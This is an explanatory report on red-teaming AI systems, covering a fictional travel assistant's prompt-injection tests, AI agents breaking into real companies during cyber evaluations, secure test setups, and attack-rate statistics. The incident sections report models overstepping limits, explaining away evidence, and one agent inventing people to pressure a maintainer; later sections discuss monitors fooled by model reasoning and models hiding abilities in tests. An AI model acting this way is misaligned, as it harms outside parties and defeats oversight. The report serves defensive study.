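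The travel company's engineers had repaired 11 of the 23 flaws by the end of the eighth day. They postponed the rest, giving each an owner and a deadline. The testers spent the last two days trying the original attacks and new variants against the repairs.

| Severity | Found | Repaired before retest | Failed first retest | Still open at the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
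| High | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Low | 7 | 0 | Not tested | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 3 | 13 |

The critical failure was the hotel payment. The engineers had successfully taught the email filter to recognise the original message, but four of 60 reworded versions got through. In the high-severity failure, hidden instructions in attachments could make the assistant tell a stranger when the customer would be away. The repair worked in English but not in Japanese. The medium-severity failure was a side effect, in which the assistant no longer acted on fake schedule changes but had started to ignore real ones.

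Over the following week the engineers tried again, and two of the testers came back for a day to check the results. This time the engineers solved the payment problem outside the model. The booking system now refused any payment until the customer pressed a button in the app, which the assistant could not press. The assistant also read genuine schedule changes correctly again. The Japanese attachments still worked in three of 50 attempts.

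### Deciding whether to release

After the red team provides its evidence, others weigh the remaining flaws against the reasons to launch and make the decision. At OpenAI, staff put the evidence on Astra's safeguards in an internal report, which included details too useful to attackers to publish. The Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

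OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that can block its own employees from using a model. After these evaluations, it restricted access to Astra for a period before making it widely available inside the company as a coding agent. It also paused work that didn't yet comply with its new safeguards. Testing a model before internal use makes sense if the model can act on its own, because it could do damage inside the company before any customer had used it.

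At the travel company, the product owner and the head of security met three weeks after the exercise began. One high-severity finding was still open, but no critical ones were. Under the conditions they had set at the start, they could launch only if they removed the feature behind that finding, so they stopped the assistant from reading attachments. They released it to 2,000 customers and agreed to expand only after the attachment repair passed a retest in all three languages. The signed record listed all 13 open findings. The product owner wanted a full launch because many customers receive their tickets as attachments, and had that objection added to the record.

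### Starting again after release

Microsoft's last lesson is that the work of securing an AI system is never complete. Its team recommends repeated rounds of attacking and fixing to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. OpenAI runs automated red-teaming continuously while its models are on the market and has a rapid-response team for newly reported flaws.

Most companies don't have the resources for a full exercise after every update. The travel company reran its recorded attacks automatically each time it changed the model, the instructions or the filters, which took less than an hour. It planned a smaller exercise with human testers every three months. Any new tool would also require a new threat model. The first request for one came six weeks after launch, sooner than expected, when the product owner asked to let the assistant rent cars, which meant giving it access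 to customers' driving licences.

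## How can the testing itself do harm?

A test can harm uninvolved people if the model can reach their computers. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testing can also produce information that would help an attacker, and it can distress the testers.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

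Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the affected organisations four days later. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

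All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computer. Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers, supplied the environments. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

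| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked one company in four separate runs and reached a database of customer or business records | Identified the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation and carried on until the session timed out |
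| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | At first concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup, writing that the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. By September it had concluded that this account relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now finds two faults in the models' behaviour: "biased reasoning", in which they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

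The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise about as often as before.

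These experiments make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 was simply fooled, but they don't show that causing damage was its goal. Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide evidence. Anthropic is judging its own product, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts what models do on the real internet.

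Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, but a model that recognised the mistake and stopped would have done much less damage.

### Meta, Google and a government tester

Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, and Meta said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the error occurred at Irregular. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. A source told CNN (2026) that some of the test environments deliberately allow limited internet access to imitate real threats, and that this one had a rare setup fault.

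Google's three incidents happened in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular was running a capture-the-flag exercise whose fictional target shared a name with a real company. Gemini got into three companies' systems and stopped when it identified them as real. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July and has since fixed the known problems on its side.

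Google contacted the affected companies but made no public announcement until September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported the incidents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) adds that Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. Google fulfilled its most urgent duty by telling the victims, but Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same supplier, so a fault that one found was likely to matter to the others.

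*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a different kind of incident. AISI had deliberately left its agents connected to the internet because a human attacker would have access too. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

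### Why this matters for red-teaming

All of these were capability tests rather than red-team exercises. A capability test measures how well a model can do something dangerous, and developers often run it without the outer safeguards because a filter would hide part of what the model can do.

Red-teaming an agent carries the same risk. The testers give the agent tools, may switch off some safeguards, and try to make it do something harmful. If they succeed and the mailbox or payment system turns out to be real, the test does real damage. Anthropic also red-teams the isolated environments themselves by asking unreleased models to escape from them, so a successful attack means that a model has escaped. Red-teaming a chatbot without tools is much safer in this respect because the chatbot can only produce text.

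The Hiroshima code asks developers to test in secure environments. An environment with an internet connection that nobody knew about does not meet that request on any sensible reading, and hiring a contractor doesn't change this, because the G7 addresses the request to the developer. AISI's case is less clear. Its virtual machines kept the agents away from its own systems but not from the public, and the G7 doesn't say whom a secure environment should protect. (The code is for developers, so it doesn't cover AISI anyway.)

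### What a secure test environment needs

#### Isolation that someone has tested

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its one layer of defence. It now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to disconnect the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. The only connection should be to the interface that runs the model.

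OpenAI's agents escaped through a vulnerability that nobody knew about, so checking the closed environment's settings is not enough. Anthropic therefore asks testers to first have the model look for a way out. A human supervises closely, the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and ideally a second closed environment surrounds the first.

Some tests need internet access, and AISI now requires staff to justify each decision to grant it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening its controls.

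#### Clear limits and a way to stop

Anthropic recommends that every prompt list the permitted targets and actions. It also recommends giving limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than stating that there is no internet access. That statement may be false, and it may lead the model to treat everything it finds as fake.

Testers should also check that the task can be solved within the rules. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that this was impossible. A persistent agent then has a reason to look for a solution outside the rules, although AISI saw some of the same behaviour when the agent had everything it needed.

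Written limits can lose their effect within a few turns. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the permitted scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. A test therefore needs a stop mechanism outside the model and a way for the model to end a task that has gone wrong.

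#### Monitoring during the run

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and a monitor built for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape. If it finds either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

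A monitor's reliability also depends on what it reads. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that also checks network traffic has evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

#### Notifying the people affected

A tester whose model reaches someone else's system should tell the owner promptly, since the owner may not know. Before the test starts, the company should decide who will notify owners and what evidence to keep. AISI alerted GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to notify users and remove what the agents had left behind.

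US federal agencies published their most detailed guidance yet on securing test environments in October 2026, but Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, points out that it is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

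The agencies' definition of an incident fits red-teaming poorly because it covers only harmful actions that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" told the agent to take. Suppose a red-teamer hides an instruction in an email, and the agent obeys it and damages a stranger's system. Read literally, the definition excludes this case because an adversary gave the instruction. A company's own rules should still require it to notify the system's owner.

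### Handling dangerous findings

A good red-team log is also a set of instructions for attacking the system. For example, someone who stole Anthropic's library of successful attacks could try them on any product that still has the flaws those attacks exploit. Developers should protect these records about as carefully as model weights and give access only to people who need them.

Material left over from one run can make another more dangerous, as AISI's incident shows. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Testers should remove such material between runs, including any outside the test environment.

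Testing sometimes produces a dangerous model. To study what causes reckless behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. The resulting model attacked simulated outside systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic used another model to simulate the results of the trained model's actions, so it had no real systems to attack during those tests. The weights of such a model still need protection. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and it blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

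Whether to publish is a separate decision. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript but held back others to protect the affected organisations. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, experts review all of the Forum's material on AI and cyber threats before publication because such material can create security risks. The Forum is an industry body, and such a review could also hide results that are merely embarrassing. A company can reduce suspicion of this by giving the full version to a regulator or an outside investigator, as Anthropic has agreed to do with METR.

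When a test concerns weapons, it is often better not to create the dangerous material at all. A tester may be able to show that a safeguard has failed without collecting every step of a working method.

### The strain on testers

Red-teamers who look for violent, sexual or hateful responses have to read them and often write the prompts that produce them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing a malicious user can itself harm a tester's mental health. It treats this as a workplace safety problem and looks for remedies in jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy, content moderation and conflict photography. The argument relies largely on those parallels, so it gives good reasons for precautions but doesn't establish how many red-teamers suffer lasting harm.

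An early Anthropic project had more reassuring results. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes warning paid crowdworkers about the content and letting them choose subjects they could tolerate. In surveys, the workers generally reported enjoying the task. But an employee assigned to test a model on child abuse or suicide for months, without that choice, may have a very different experience.

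Microsoft's AI red team recommends mental health support for testers and procedures that let them step away when they need to. Managers can also rotate people between subjects and limit the time anyone spends on the worst material. Automated attackers reduce the number of disturbing prompts that people have to write, but someone still has to check the responses that the judge flags. Those are likely to be the worst ones, so a reviewer may read fewer responses but find the work more distressing.

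## What does a red-team result prove?

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists. If a tester gets an email agent to forward private documents and a colleague can repeat the attack, that is enough to show, without statistics, that the agent can leak documents. A failed attack proves much less, because the next one might work. Most published results are percentages, but an attack success rate depends on the testers' methods as well as the model. In one 2026 test, the same model had an attack success rate of either 6% or 77%, depending on how the testers chose their attacks.

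### What goes into an attack success rate

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed, but many published rates instead give the share of attack *goals* that the testers achieved, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A goal is one thing the model should refuse to do, such as helping to build a phishing website, and testers may try many times to achieve it. Suppose a team tries each of 10 goals 100 times and succeeds 12 times in all, on six different goals. Its attack success rate is 1.2% if it counts attempts and 60% if it counts goals.

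The number of tries per goal can matter more than the quality of the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which a new attack method achieved 89% of its goals and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each goal, and the older one had one. The researchers also asked an older model, Llama 2, a set of unmodified "harmful" questions 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more varied. Llama 2 answered 83% of the questions at least once. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, although a different judge assessed the answers.

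Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found the same effect on a larger scale. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Commercial products have filters that these models lacked, so the figures for those products would differ. But a rate based on one try per request tends to understate how many harmful requests an attacker can get answered by repeating them.

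A red-team result depends just as much on the choice of attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the research group FAR.AI, using 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer had put together by hand. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as chemistry. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

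The attack goals can be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues put a widely used set of 160 "harmful" questions to Llama 2, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They checked the set's ten questions on political activity against OpenAI's rules and found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, was borderline in seven and was fine in two. A model that answers acceptable questions like these gets a worse score for behaving properly. The goals also need to suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* says that a success rate for a banking chatbot, for example, means little unless the attacks concern banking. It also says that a rate from one session may not recur in the next, and suggests repeating the whole test several times.

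### When the judge is wrong

The judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a successful attack (a false negative).

Suppose that attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time, and that the judge has a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%. In 10,000 attempts, 100 attacks succeed and the judge catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 fail, but the judge wrongly flags 198. It reports 288 successes, or 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of those reported successes never happened. As a formula:

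reported rate = (1 − false-negative rate) × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

When few attacks succeed, the judge's false positives outnumber its false negatives, and the model looks worse than it is. The opposite happens when successes are common, so with the same judge and a true success rate of 60%, the reported rate would be 54.8%.

A team that has measured its judge's errors can estimate the true rate from the reported one. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the reported rate, then divides by 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates: (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01. However, when the true rate is low, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the team used a false-positive rate of 2.5% instead of 2%, it would get a true rate of 0.4% instead of 1%.

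Repeated attempts make false positives much more serious. If a team makes 100 attempts at a goal and all fail, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of failures as successes has an 87% chance of flagging at least one, provided its errors are independent. Someone should therefore read the flagged responses before the team counts the goal as achieved.

Real judges can be worse than the one in this example. Timm and colleagues compared theirs, which combined three automated scores, with human labels on 600 responses. It agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. The miss rate was 33% in biology and only 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model equally weak in both subjects would look safer in biology.

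Judges can also make different kinds of mistake on different models, which skews comparisons between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly, yet its measured success rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe way of answering for a harmful one, and Claude 2.1 answered that way more than other models did.

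### Which rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not show that the new drug is better. Two success rates likewise need to measure the same thing, with the same kind of goals, number of tries and assumed attacker. The measurements also need to be valid, which means that the goals are really harmful and that the judge's errors don't favour one side.

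Comparisons between companies rarely meet these conditions. Comparing two versions of one product is easier, because the same team can rerun the same attacks with the same judge. The lower rate in Anthropic's second browser test is good evidence that the new defences helped against those attacks, but not that they would help equally against others. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, reports the difference between a model's scores under normal use and under attack, using the same evaluators for both. This at least separates the effect of the attacks from the model's ordinary failures.

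Using identical attacks isn't always fair either. For example, the jailbreaks OpenAI used to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol targeted earlier GPT models. The ranking of two results can also depend on the number of tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two attack methods on GPT-4.1 mini. The method that was weaker with one try per goal was stronger with 15.

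Chance can also produce a difference. If one company reports five successes in 100 attempts and another reports ten in 100, their models may be equally robust. Two identical models would differ by at least that much in about one in five comparisons.

Red-teaming can still be useful when its results can't be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that many exercises aim to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody expected, and don't need to produce a percentage.

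### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attacks, chosen at random from all the attacks it is worried about, and every one fails. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For *n* failures, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is nearly 3/*n*.

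| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this still allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 300 failed attempts can't distinguish a model on which the attack never works from one on which it would work almost 10,000 times in a million attempts.

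Some software shows no uncertainty when every attack fails. A common way to calculate error bars is to resample the results many times and see how much the answer varies. If there were no successes, every resample also contains none, so the error bars run from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, notes one such case in which the exact upper bound was 3.6%.

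Finding only a few successes also leaves the true success rate uncertain. At the fictional travel company, two successes in a sample of 200 unflagged attacks suggested a rate of 1%, but they are consistent with any rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The judge could therefore have missed anywhere from about 14 to more than 400 successes across all 11,690 unflagged attacks.

If a flaw works once in 1,000 tries, a tester who stops after 300 tries has only a 26% chance of seeing it. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance of failing every time is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. With 3,000 tries, the attacker's chance of success rises to 95%. Attackers can often automate their tries, so limiting the number of suspicious requests per account may protect the system more than a slightly better refusal rate would.

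### Attackers who learn

All of these bounds assume random and independent attempts. A team that tests 300 rewordings of one trick has made closer to one independent attempt than to 300. If the trick doesn't work, most of the rewordings will fail too, and the team will have learned little about other tricks.

The assumption of random sampling is even less realistic, because attackers adapt. The hundredth try may be much more likely to work than the first. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it or share it, and its later success rate doesn't depend on how rare it was among random attempts. The 1% bound applies only to the success rate of attacks like those in the test, not to the best attack someone could invent.

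*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 recent defences. The defences' inventors had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had used fixed sets of attacks or weak methods that didn't adapt to the defence. Running more of the same tests would have tightened the upper bound on the attack success rate without correcting the wrong impression.

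Finding no failures is stronger evidence when testers adapted their attacks than when they ran a much larger fixed set, even though nobody can express that evidence as a precise percentage. Its strength depends on the testers' skill, their access and how long they tried.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Two teams can compare their lists of flaws to learn something about the ones they both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

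Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the total is 15 / 0.3 = 50. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain undiscovered.

A variant called the Chapman estimate works better with small numbers. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, gives the formula. Here it yields 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47 flaws in total, 18 of them unseen. The answer depends heavily on a few shared findings. With four instead of six, the simple method gives a total of 75, and with eight it gives about 38.

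Software engineers have long used overlap to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for security, in which a review team finds vulnerabilities, leaves them unfixed, and waits to see whether the testing team finds them again. The method assumes that both teams examine the same unchanged system, that they work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that the lists contain only real flaws, correctly matched. Each failure pushes the estimate in a predictable direction:

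| What goes wrong | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Both teams have the same training and try the same attacks | Too low |
| Some flaws are much easier to find than others | Too low |
| Someone counts two different flaws as the same one | Too low |
| The teams divide the subjects between them | Too high |
| Engineers fix the first team's findings before the second team starts | Too high |
| The teams describe one flaw in two ways, and nobody notices | Too high |
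| Some findings are not real flaws | Too high |

False findings raise the estimated total because they lengthen a team's list without adding to the overlap. If three of the second team's 15 findings were mistakes, the correct calculation would be 20 × 12 / 6 = 40. Ecologists have the same problem when an error in a genetic test creates a "ghost" animal that nobody can catch again.

At the travel company, human testers found 17 flaws and automated attacks found nine, with three in common. The simple method therefore gives an estimated total of 51 flaws, leaving 28 undiscovered. That estimate is probably too high, because the two methods covered different areas. Two human teams from the same company are more likely to produce an estimate that is too low, since they share tools, training and ideas about what an attack looks like. Once someone has removed the false findings and checked the matches,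 their estimate is best treated as a minimum.

For AI models, the hardest part may be deciding what counts as one flaw. Ten prompts that exploit the same weakness could count as one finding or ten, so the teams have to agree on a rule before they compare lists. A rude answer and a stolen payment also count equally in the estimate, so it should use only findings above an agreed severity. The estimate applies only to the version both teams tested, which a developer may replace within days.

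### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can't try every harmful request a million times before each release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary testing lacks the statistical resolution to measure severe but rare behaviour. Several groups have looked for ways to predict such behaviour from smaller tests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful response instead of only recording whether it did. A prompt that fails in a single test may still have a 2% chance of working. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful response. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts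 about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

A tenfold error is large for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a forecast with that error is still much better than assuming that zero successes mean zero risk. The forecasting method underestimated the worst prompt's probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in real use would resemble those in the test and that attackers would not adapt. They checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the original test because checking them at billions of requests would have cost too much.

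Angell and colleagues used a different method, importance sampling, to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gave harmful answers far more often, then collected its responses. They gave a harmful response less weight the more likely it was to come from the unsafe version than from the original, so one that was 1,000 times more likely counted as one-thousandth of a harmful response. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

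This method suits internal teams, since it requires changing the model and reading the exact probability of each response. It also showed that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one prompt is weak evidence about another.

Feng and colleagues predicted how many goals an attacker would achieve in 1,000 tries each from the results of 100 tries. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simplest alternative. They assumed that the chance of success varies from goal to goal according to a standard statistical curve, the beta distribution, and used the results to estimate a number called alpha, which determines how fast successes accumulate:

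share achieved after *N* tries = 1 − (share not achieved after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^alpha

For example, suppose attackers achieve 40% of their goals in 100 tries. The formula predicts that they will achieve 76% in 1,000 tries if alpha is 0.4, but 52% if alpha is 0.1. The two cases look identical after 100 tries, so a company that publishes only the 40% figure doesn't give readers enough information to judge the risk.

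The curve doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* applied a modified version of the method to another kind of attack and found that the goals fell into two groups, some that the attack achieved on nearly every try and many that it achieved rarely. A single beta distribution could not represent both groups. A team that wants to use such a forecast should first try some of the goals more times and check whether the prediction holds.

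### Measuring the effort instead

A success rate does not show how hard the attacker had to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models that receive the same harmful request. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth try. If the test allows ten tries, both score 100%. Traditional security engineers avoid this problem by estimating a system's "work factor", the effort needed to break it.

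Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the effort of an attack in computing operations. They tested a small and a larger version of the model Qwen2.5 with an attack that uses little computing power. It succeeded within ten tries on 99% of requests to the small version and 94% of requests to the larger one, so the two looked almost equally weak. But the attack needed nearly three times as much computing power to succeed half the time against the larger version. With an attack that uses much more computing power, the difference was twentyfold. A real attacker would presumably choose the attack that uses less, so a developer who reports only the other one exaggerates the protection.

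Another measure is how long an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes tests of two leading models released six months apart. An expert got past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. Testers got past the safeguards of both models, and of every other system the institute had tested by then, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown the improvement.

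Protection varied by subject, even within one model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, said that jailbreaking the model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects, so a single average would have been misleading.

Expert time is an imperfect measure too, because it depends on which expert did the work, and testing a handful of people can't show how much it varies. The seven hours were the time needed to find the jailbreak. Someone who obtained a copy could use it much faster, at least until the developer fixed it. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that its measure shows whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

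FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues estimated that a random search would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a minimum cost of about $14,000 for these models. This minimum follows from the same reasoning as the upper bounds above. After many failures, a high success rate is unlikely, so an attacker should expect to pay for many more tries. When a test finds no jailbreaks, reporting this minimum cost is more informative than reporting "0%".

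The $14,000 figure applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, so a skilled attacker might pay less. They also say the dollar figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend.

### Models that recognise a test

More attempts reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time in real use but never when the model recognises a test. After 30,000 failed attempts, the large sample would make the team more confident in an upper bound of 0.01% on the success rate, which is a hundredth of the real rate.

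The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, concludes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. It warns that developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release.

The evidence that models deliberately exploit this is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that a model was underperforming on purpose. It found no model reasoning about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The monitor could read only what the models wrote, so it would have missed a model that adjusted its behaviour without mentioning it. The institute also confirmed that models can hide their abilities when told to.

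In a jailbreak test, it matters why the model refuses. A model that refuses because it detects an attack is doing what the developer wants, and it should also refuse a real attacker. The result is misleading if the model refuses because of something found only in tests, such as an obviously invented company or a mailbox full of messages from the same day. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model acts more recklessly than it would with a customer because it treats the scenario as fake.

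To check whether a model resists attacks more when it recognises a test, a team can run the same attacks twice, once in its usual environment and once after removing everything that might reveal the test. If the success rate rises, the earlier figure was too low. If it stays the same, the team still can't rule out the problem, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

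## What do internal red teams miss?

Outside testers have repeatedly found serious flaws in AI systems that the developers' own staff had already tested. Internal red teams also miss whole kinds of harm, such as discrimination and the effects of disinformation, because attacking a system is a poor way to measure those harms. But the public record probably makes internal teams look worse than they are, since companies seldom announce the flaws their own teams catch.

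### When two companies swapped tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their own models' safeguards to keep them from interrupting the tests.

When users tried to override a developer's standing instructions, Claude followed those instructions about as well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better. It resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario it matched o3 after OpenAI corrected for mistakes by its automated judge. In another test, Opus 4's reasoning identified an attempt to extract a password and concluded that it should return an empty reply, but the model then revealed the password while explaining why. In Anthropic's tests,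 o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

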